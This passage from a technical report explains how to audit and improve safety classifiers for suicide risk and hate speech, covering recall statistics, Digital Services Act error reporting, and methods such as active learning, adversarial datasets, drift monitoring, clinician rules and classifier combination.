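Another part of the audit suggests that many of them were. Clinicians read 600 random conversations from the 20,000, without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. At that rate, about 200 of the full sample would contain risk. The classifier missed at least 80 of these, so its recall over the whole sample would be at most 60%. An estimate based on six cases is very rough, and the true share could be as high as 2.2%. Even then, about 430 conversations would contain risk, and recall would be at most about 81%.

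The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations, which made up for most of the classifier's misses. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the session. In another, the chatbot persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no helpline number until two sessions later. In the third, it calmed the user without offering resources, though the user had received them a week earlier and did again three days later.

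Stamatis and colleagues report these three cases as a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. That rate understates how often the chatbot failed, because the classifier had already caught 456 of the 800 and the psychologists found no risk in another 264. In the remaining 80, where the user depended on the chatbot alone, the chatbot gave no resources in 3, or 3.8%.

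One user had explained to the chatbot Ash a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how urgent they were. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier didn't flag the messages, but Ash interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. A classifier would probably give such messages very low scores, so reviewers who read only texts just below the threshold would miss them.

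### What a sample without failures can prove

In the 600 random conversations, the chatbot gave crisis resources in all six that contained risk. Zero failures in a sample doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

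Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, finding no failures in 600 conversations gives an upper limit of 3/600, or 0.5%, on the failure rate. The team also applied the rule to the 318 September conversations that the judge had flagged in only one or two of its four checks. None was a confirmed failure, so the upper limit for conversations just below the December threshold is 0.94%.

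The half-percent limit is a share of all conversations, and only about 1% of those contained any risk. If Ash failed in 0.5% of all conversations, it would fail in about half of those where someone needed help. Stamatis and colleagues warn against treating the limit as an estimate of recall.

To learn about recall, only the conversations with risk count. The judge flagged all six, a measured recall of 100%. If its true recall were r, it would catch six out of six with probability r⁶. The team's 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the lower limit is where

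r⁶ = 0.025, which gives r = 0.54

A judge that misses nearly half of cases could therefore still catch six in a row by luck. (With the 5% used in the rule of three, the limit would be 61%.) The team divides the three known failures by the judge's recall, with 54% as the lower limit, to estimate that the 20,000 conversations contained between 3 and 5.5 failures. This assumes that the judge catches failures as easily as other cases. The cases that the chatbot fails to recognise may well be harder for the judge too, which would make the estimate too low.

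To show with 95% confidence that recall is above 95%, an auditor needs at least 59 positive cases, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. With 59 cases, the system must catch every one. The table shows the sample sizes needed for other levels of recall. Its last column uses OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

| Recall to be shown | Positive cases, with no misses | Random texts if 1% are positive | Random texts if 0.05% are positive |
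|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Above 80% | 14 | 1,400 | 28,000 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 2,900 | 58,000 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 5,900 | 118,000 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 29,900 | 598,000 |

These sample sizes supply the required number of positives only on average, so an auditor should plan to read more. If the classifier misses one positive, the test requires 93 positives instead of 59. Even a classifier with a true recall of 97% would catch all 59, and so pass the test, only about one time in six. The calculation also assumes that the readers recognise every positive case, although clinicians often disagree about risk.

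Few companies could have clinicians read 118,000 messages. A second judge or score bands would let them collect 59 positives much faster, but positives that a judge found can show only how well the classifier handles cases the judge can find. A practical audit would use the judge to find many misses and a smaller random sample to estimate how many the judge overlooks.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

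The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Under the template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", with separate figures for each type of system, such as each classifier. The largest platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language. But a platform can't calculate recall from removed content alone. It also has to look for violations in what it left up, and although it must describe its method, the template doesn't specify how to search.

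Reports for July to December 2025 were the first to follow the template in full, according to Maynard's *New*, which introduces a dashboard of data from 30 services. The table gives figures from TikTok's EU reports, as covered by Social Media Today, and from Meta's own reports, which are global and aren't filings under the Act.

| Service and period | Removals | Automated share | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
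| TikTok, July to December 2025 | about 112 million | 93.8% | 97.6% of automated decisions |
| TikTok, January to June 2026 | about 104 million | 94.1% | – |
| Facebook, July to September 2025 | under 1% of content | – | above 90% of all removals |
| Instagram, July to September 2025 | under 1% of content | – | above 87% of all removals |

If 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions were correct, about 2.5 million were wrong in six months. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts Meta's errors at about one removal in ten, close to the rate Meta reported for mid-2026. The two companies' figures can't be compared directly, because TikTok's covers only automated decisions in the EU, while Meta's also includes decisions by people.

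None of the figures in the table measures how many violations were missed. TikTok can count only the violations it found, so the 93.8% is not recall, although Social Media Today describes it as the share of "all violating content" that automated systems acted on. For the following half-year, Social Media Today (2026) gives the equivalent figure as a share of removals. A platform that found one violation in ten and removed nearly all of those automatically could report the same percentage.

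The template does require platforms to report a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views, which is closer to a count of misses. Meta already publishes this share, called prevalence, worldwide for several kinds of violation. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% over the same period, which Meta attributes to world events. Prevalence therefore depends on what people post as well as on what the classifiers miss, and we can't calculate recall from it without knowing how much violating content people posted in total.

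Appeals provide much larger numbers, but mostly for wrongful removals rather than misses, because a person whose post stays up has no reason to appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years. These were 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested (Agence Europe, 2026). People are probably more likely to appeal when they think a decision was wrong, so the 30% isn't the platforms' overall error rate. Users can also complain when a platform refuses to act on content they reported, and the template includes a count of new restrictions that result from complaints. Some of these restrictions confirm misses, but only of content that somebody saw and reported.

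Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who work at Meta, show how such records could still expose a poor classifier. Their paper is purely theoretical. Every removal that a platform reverses on the original evidence is an error it has admitted, so 47,000 reversals among a million removals mean that at least 4.7% were wrong, apart from any reversals that were themselves mistakes. In the same way, if T is the number of correct removals and C is the number of violations that the platform removed only after a user reported them, then

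recall ≤ T / (T + C)

With a million correct removals and 140,000 confirmed reports, recall is at most 88%. The same calculation works for Ash's classifier, using the cases the psychologists found instead of users' reports. The people who appeal or report don't need to be typical, because unreported errors can only make the true figure worse. But T must include violations removed by any system the platform uses, or the upper limit will be too low.

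Confirmed reports show only the minimum number of misses. A platform with few confirmed reports may have few misses, or it may have users who don't report and staff who reject most of the reports they get. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the Act doesn't define "accuracy". A company could define it as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal, then improve its score by granting fewer appeals. The Act also doesn't require companies to set a target in advance, so a company can report a poor figure without breaking a commitment.

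User reports help even less with suicide risk in private chats, because nobody else sees the messages and the person at risk is unlikely to report that the system missed the risk. The company will therefore learn of most misses only if it samples the conversations the system didn't flag.

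## Ways to reduce missed cases and false alarms

After collecting missed messages, a developer still has to work out why the classifier missed them, because each remedy works only on certain causes.

| Cause of the errors | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a rare harm | Active learning | Labelling |
| Misleading cues, such as the names of groups | Texts written to fool the classifier, paired texts | Skilled writers, sometimes more false alarms |
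| New topics, platforms or slang | Pooled datasets, examples in the prompt, retraining | Lower accuracy elsewhere |
| Rules that change | A model that reads the policy | Computation |
| Evidence spread over several conversations | Safety summaries | Privacy |
| Errors that need clinical knowledge to correct | Rules written by clinicians | False alarms when the facts are unclear |
| Borderline texts | Calibrated scores and a second opinion | Reviewers' time |
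| Blind spots of a single classifier | A second classifier | More false alarms or more misses |

### Choosing which texts to label

If a company labels random messages, nearly all the labels will be "harmless". In active learning, people use the current classifier to help choose which texts to label next. Markov and colleagues used this method to build OpenAI's 2022 system. They scored a large random sample of text from OpenAI's live service, then chose some texts at random, which kept ordinary traffic in the training data. They chose others that scored above a threshold in some category and so were likely to be harmful. The rest had scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

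Of the texts chosen by active learning, 1.85% involved self-harm, compared with 0.09% of randomly chosen ones. A team that labels 2,000 texts would therefore get about 37 self-harm examples instead of about two. For the other categories, active learning found between 10 and 22 times as many harmful texts as random sampling. After three rounds of about 2,000 labels each, the classifier had also improved more in every category than it did with random sampling.

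Labelled text from the live service made the largest difference for self-harm. A model trained on public data had an average precision of 0.06 for self-harm on live traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.09, and adding 60,000 labelled texts from the service raised it to 0.62. The synthetic examples helped more with hate (0.42 to 0.55), where the team had designed many of them to correct a known bias. The model got worse when the team added a much larger set of machine-written texts without checking the labels.

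Synthetic text may be more useful when a developer has almost no real examples. In *PersonaHate*, a detector's score on hate against migrant workers rose from 33 to 69 out of 100 after training on synthetic texts about that group, and to 84 with synthetic texts about many groups.

Shubeli and colleagues found that how texts were chosen for labeling hardly mattered. They compared random selection with four rules based on a model's uncertainty or on disagreement between two models. After 2,000 human labels, the average AUC was between 0.899 and 0.906 for every method. This finding is compatible with the earlier result because 41% to 53% of the texts in their test sets were hateful. A random sample from such a collection already contains plenty of hateful text, so active learning helps little.

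Adding a language model's labels did help in their experiment. BERT reached an average AUC of 0.765 with 200 human labels, and 0.865 when the team also trained it on labels that Llama 3 had given with high confidence. With 2,000 human labels, the advantage shrank to 0.008. The method therefore gives the most benefit to small teams with little money for labelling.

Active learning can miss harmful texts that the classifier scores very low, because only the random part of the sample can include them.

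### Texts written to fool the classifier

People can also deliberately search for texts that a classifier gets wrong. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators write texts that an encoder would misclassify. The team first trained the encoder on 468,928 texts from 11 public datasets. Annotators saw the encoder's classification of each text immediately and adjusted their approach. After each round of about 10,000 texts, the team retrained the encoder and the annotators tried to fool the new version. Four rounds produced 41,255 texts, now known as the DynaHate dataset.

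The first version of the model misclassified 54.7% of the annotators' texts, and the fourth misclassified 27.7%. This comparison is rough because, from the second round on, half of the texts were edits that annotators made without seeing the model's classifications. In a fairer comparison, which tested every version on the same texts from the last round, macro-F1 was about 61 for the first two versions, 75 for the third and 76 for the fourth. Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%, but annotators in the second round had worked from a list of known weaknesses, many of which HateCheck also tests.

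In the last round, the encoder still misclassified 44.5% of texts that expressed hostility indirectly, compared with 18.3% of threats. The project also took four months, with two experts supervising annotators who were paid £16 an hour. Even then, the encoder partly learned the annotators' habits, and its scores dropped substantially when the team tested it on texts by people whose writing it had not trained on.

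### Pairs that differ in one place

Much of DynaHate consists of pairs of texts in which a small edit changes the correct label. Suppose the harmful text is "Throw the lamplighters out of our school" and the harmless one is "Throw the old chairs out of our school". Training changes each weight in proportion to (y − score) × h, as explained earlier. If both texts score 0.6, then (y − score) is +0.4 for the harmful text and −0.6 for the harmless one. These add up to −0.2 for the features they share, such as talk of throwing something out, so the weights on those features fall, while the weight on "lamplighters" rises. Once the two scores add up to 1, the changes to the shared features' weights cancel, and the pair changes only the weights on the words that differ.

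*Disarming Strategic Text*, a Microsoft paper by Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues (2025), describes a way to automate the production of such pairs. Several language models first have to agree on which words make a text break the policy. A model then rewrites those words to comply, and a final check keeps the new text only if its label changes. On advertisements and toxic comments, training with these pairs raised average precision by up to 6.3 points. The proportion of pairs that helped most differed between tasks, so developers have to find it by testing. The final check also relies on a model, so it can approve a rewrite that a person would still find offensive.

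Training on pairs can increase false alarms. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) reports that models trained on paired texts about sexism and hate had higher false positive rates than models trained without them. One possible cause is that the texts in a pair, like the lamplighters pair, differ mainly in the group's name, so the classifier may learn that the name itself is hateful. A second pair, with "Invite the lamplighters to our school" as the harmless text, would counteract this. Vidgen and colleagues asked for both kinds of edit. Their annotators sometimes replaced the group with something like the local council, and sometimes kept the group and made the statement friendly.

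### Pooling datasets

Hate-speech datasets are difficult to pool because their definitions of hate differ. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, combined 36 English datasets, with about 650,000 examples, while keeping their definitions separate. Each training prompt contains a text and a question from that text's dataset, such as whether the text is sexist or whom it targets. The same comment can then be labeled offensive under one question and not hateful under another without the labels contradicting each other.

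Edman and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, which took about a day on one graphics processor. Over 17 tests, it averaged 70.3 out of 100, compared with 68.0 for models trained separately on each dataset. To measure performance on new material, they also trained versions that left out the dataset under test. These averaged 56.4, compared with 50.4 for the model without this training.

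The averages include tasks that most moderation systems don't need, such as rewriting rude text politely. In five of the tests, the model only has to decide whether a text is hateful, offensive or hostile to women. The average macro-F1 on these five is 67.4 without the training, 73.2 when the pool leaves out the dataset under test, and 78.2 when it includes that dataset. Pooling other datasets therefore gave a little more than half of the full improvement without any labels from the new dataset. But on two of the five, HASOC and HatEval, the versions that had not trained on the dataset did worse than the original Qwen3.

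### Examples in the prompt

A developer can adapt a language model without changing its weights by putting labelled examples in its prompt. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025) used this method to have the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 flag toxic, negative or spam messages. With 48 examples from public benchmarks in the prompt, its F1 was 88.7 on the benchmarks and 79.5 on posts from the social network Mastodon. With examples from Mastodon and a short reason for each label, its F1 on the Mastodon posts rose to 87.5. They made both changes at once, so this figure doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

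According to Zhang and colleagues, a single example or definition can make a model block or allow a category that a user chooses. So if pupils start using a new insult, their school could add it to the prompt on the day a teacher reports it.

Edman and colleagues, however, found no prompt with examples that did as well as their plain prompt. This may be because their prompts had to work for many datasets and definitions, while the Mastodon examples closely matched the posts being tested. Examples also add computation to every check. If each example has 50 tokens, 48 of them add 2,400 tokens to the prompt for a 50-token message, although software that stores the processed examples can avoid repeating most of that work.

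### DriftGuard

Someone has to notice that language has changed before adding examples or retraining. Xin and colleagues designed DriftGuard to detect such changes automatically. It compares recent comments with an older reference set using five kinds of monitor, any of which can trigger an update. The table gives the main measurement for each monitor in two tests, one on later comments from the same collection (Civil Comments) and one on DynaHate.

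| Monitor | Alarm above | Later Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in overall wording | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Rise in the share of comments that attack a group | 0.005 | 0.033, alarm | – |
| Rise in the model's uncertainty | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.219, alarm |
| Rise in the average toxicity score | 0.03 | −0.001 | 0.141, alarm |
| Rise in the share of comments that are toxic and missed | 0.005 | 0.012, alarm | 0.131, alarm |

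The wording monitor compares how often short sequences of characters occur. The uncertainty monitor averages the entropy of the scores:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is a comment's toxicity score. H is 1 for a score of 0.5 and 0.47 for a score of 0.9, so it rises when more comments score near 0.5.

The monitor for changes in wording raised no alarm in either test, even though the model was missing more toxic comments in both. The monitor for missed comments needs correct labels. The researchers already had these, but a live system would have to wait for reviewers' decisions or use rougher signs, such as disagreement between models.

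When an alarm goes off, DriftGuard retrains the model on 800 recent comments. Of these, 35% are low-scoring toxic comments, 25% are low-scoring attacks on particular groups, 25% are high-scoring harmless comments, and 15% are comments the model is uncertain about. DynaHate lacks labels for attacks on groups, so other difficult comments took their place. The update trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed, so it needs little computation.

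Xin and colleagues compared this selection with 800 random comments, half of them toxic. The false positive rates below follow from the paper's recall and accuracy figures, assuming every version was tested on the same comments.

| Test and update | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Later Civil Comments, no update | 85% | 22% |
| Later Civil Comments, random comments | 85% | 20% |
| Later Civil Comments, DriftGuard's selection | 88% | 21% |
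| DynaHate, no update | 71% | 63% |
| DynaHate, random comments | 82% | 70% |
| DynaHate, DriftGuard's selection | 85% | 71% |

DriftGuard slightly improved detection on the later Civil Comments, raising recall without raising false alarms. On DynaHate, recall rose by 14 points, but the updated model also flagged 71% of harmless texts, so much of the gain came from flagging more texts overall.

A new threshold may explain part of that gain. The researchers chose each threshold to reach 85% recall if possible, but they set the original model's threshold on old comments and the updated models' thresholds on new ones. The original model might also have reached 85% recall on DynaHate if its threshold had been reset on new comments. The researchers should have tested this, because changing a threshold is much easier than retraining.

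### What retraining can make worse

Training on new examples changes weights that the classifier also uses for old ones. If the update includes no old examples, it can undo what the model had learned. Xin and colleagues tested their updated models only on the new comments, so they could not have detected such losses.

In some experiments, further training made classifiers worse on some kinds of text. The second version of the encoder in *Learning from the Worst* caught 91% of the hateful sentences in HateCheck, but it correctly classified only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than the first version did. Later rounds of training reversed this drop. Training Qwen3 on pooled English datasets also made it worse at classifying hate in other languages, especially slurs. Lighter training, with only 1,000 examples from each dataset, avoided most of this loss.

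Keeping old data in the training set helps. Vidgen and colleagues trained an encoder only on texts from the first round, and it scored 48 on texts from the third. It scored 67 when they added the older public datasets to its training data. Before replacing its current model, a company can check whether each new version does worse on old cases by running it on a fixed collection of them, including harmless texts that earlier versions wrongly flagged.

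### Rules written by clinicians

More data won't correct a classifier whose definition of a crisis differs from a clinician's. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology finalise four rules for a chatbot's replies. The reply must include a crisis service if the user is in crisis or discusses self-harm, and it must recommend a professional if the user's distress is moderate or worse. The other two rules forbid giving instructions for taking a medicine and encouraging self-harm or disordered eating.

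A language model answers 15 factual questions about the conversation, such as how distressed the user seems. A text search supplies a sixteenth fact, whether the reply contains the US emergency or crisis number. A program then applies the rules to these facts, so the same facts always produce the same verdict. The team checked the rules for consistency over all 393,216 valid combinations.

Lyu and colleagues compared this system with a direct judge, in which the same language model, Llama 3.3, applied the written rules itself. For the 81 messages that the clinicians said did not need a crisis service, the rule system wrongly required one in 48.1% of cases and the direct judge in 28.4%. Each missed two of the 13 messages that did need one. But the direct judge also marked 55 of 65 replies as lacking a crisis service when they already contained one, a mistake that the rule system's text search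 makes impossible.

The main advantage of the rules is that developers can trace an error to its cause. The team tested the system on 500 prompts that sounded risky but most guard models had judged harmless. After a revision, the system blocked 16% of replies, up from 6%. When the team applied the new rules to the old facts, only one of the 500 outcomes changed, so the rules were not the main cause. The revision had also reworded the factual questions, and in 56 cases the model no longer gave a clear answer about acute distress. When a fact is unknown, the system assumes the most dangerous possibility, so it blocked all 56 replies.

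Because of this caution, only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged, and most of the others received an extra line recommending professional help. If the system had treated unknown facts as harmless, it would have blocked 24 replies. If it had sent every case with an unknown fact to a person, reviewers would have received 431 of the 500. The team says the system isn't ready for real users, and two trainees' rules may not represent what most clinicians would choose.

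### Calibrated scores and second opinions

A system can send fewer cases to human reviewers if its scores reliably measure how uncertain it is. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 messages a score of 0.8, and reviewers find that 400 of them are harmful. The scores are badly calibrated, since they should be 0.4. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the system should flag only messages that score above 0.5. It therefore makes 600 errors by flagging all 1,000 messages with the original scores, but only 400 errors by flagging none with the corrected scores.

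A developer can make the correction by fitting two numbers, a and b, to freshly labelled messages:

corrected score = sigmoid(a × z + b)

Here z is the classifier's total before it applies the original sigmoid. If a is positive, the correction keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't help a classifier that ranks harmless texts above harmful ones.

Calibration on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Shubeli and colleagues kept only the labels that Llama 3 gave with at least 85% confidence. If the model were well calibrated, at most 15% of these labels would have been wrong. The actual share was 7.3% on the Davidson dataset, 24.2% on HatEval and 35.2% on HateXplain, so a check on Davidson alone would have missed the model's overconfidence on the other two. Almost all the errors on HateXplain were false positives, perhaps partly because the team counted posts without a majority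 label as not hateful.

Once the scores are reliable, the system can decide clear cases itself and send borderline ones to a person or a stronger model. If the stronger model costs 50 times as much per message and receives 5% of messages, the average cost is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 times that of the small classifier alone, compared with 50 times if the stronger model handled every message. When there are too many messages to review, reviewers can start with the highest-scoring ones. A message about suicide shouldn't wait in a queue, so the system could show a helpline immediately and leave only more intrusive steps to a reviewer.

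When only uncertain messages go to a stronger model, that model can't correct the first classifier's confident errors. If 8% of harmful messages score below the range that goes to the stronger model, recall can't exceed 92%, however good that model is. Checking where two models disagree can reveal some of these errors. In Shubeli and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3's label was wrong for 39.7% of the texts on which it and BERT disagreed most, compared with 25.5% of randomly chosen texts. But this requires running both models on every message, and it misses errors that both models make.

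### Combining classifiers

A system with two classifiers can flag a text when either one flags it or only when both do. Suppose one has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, and the other has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 3%. If their errors are independent, both miss a harmful text with probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so a system that flags a text when either one does has a recall of 99.5%. Requiring both to flag it gives a recall of 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful.

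| Rule | Harmful messages caught, on average | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Second classifier alone | 90 | 297 | 23% |
| Either may flag | 99.5 | 489 | 17% |
| Both must agree | 85.5 | 6 | 93% |

A flag from either classifier is enough reason to show a helpline banner, which does little harm when it appears unnecessarily, but automatic deletion is better reserved for posts that both classifiers flag. A platform can use both rules at once by deleting posts that both classifiers flag and sending posts that only one flags to a reviewer.

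In practice, two classifiers' errors are seldom independent. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 harmful messages use slang that neither classifier's training data covers. The first classifier misses 40 of these and 10 of the other 900, so its recall is 95%. The second misses 60 of the slang messages and 40 of the others, so its recall is 90%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss about 24 of the slang messages (100 × 0.4 × 0.6) and fewer than one of the others, so their combined recall is 97.6%. If their errors were independent across all 1,000 messages, both would miss only five, and combined recall would be 99.5%.

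Classifiers trained on the same public datasets are likely to share many of these gaps. They also learn the same mistaken labels and misleading cues. If the word "gay" raises both classifiers' scores, requiring them to agree won't prevent the false alarm. Training one model on another's labels, as Shubeli and colleagues did with BERT and Llama 3, can pass on the labeling model's mistakes. Asking the same model several times is even less likely to reveal gaps in what it knows. Llama 3's labels on HateXplain were averaged over ten differently worded prompts, and more than a third of the confident labels were still wrong.

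Combining two systems helps most when they differ in their training data or in the information they receive. The chatbot Ash, for example, offered crisis resources in nearly all the confirmed cases that its separate safety classifier had missed. Before paying for a second classifier, a company can measure how much it would add by running it on harmful messages that the first one missed. A second classifier that catches 90% of harmful messages overall may catch only half of those.
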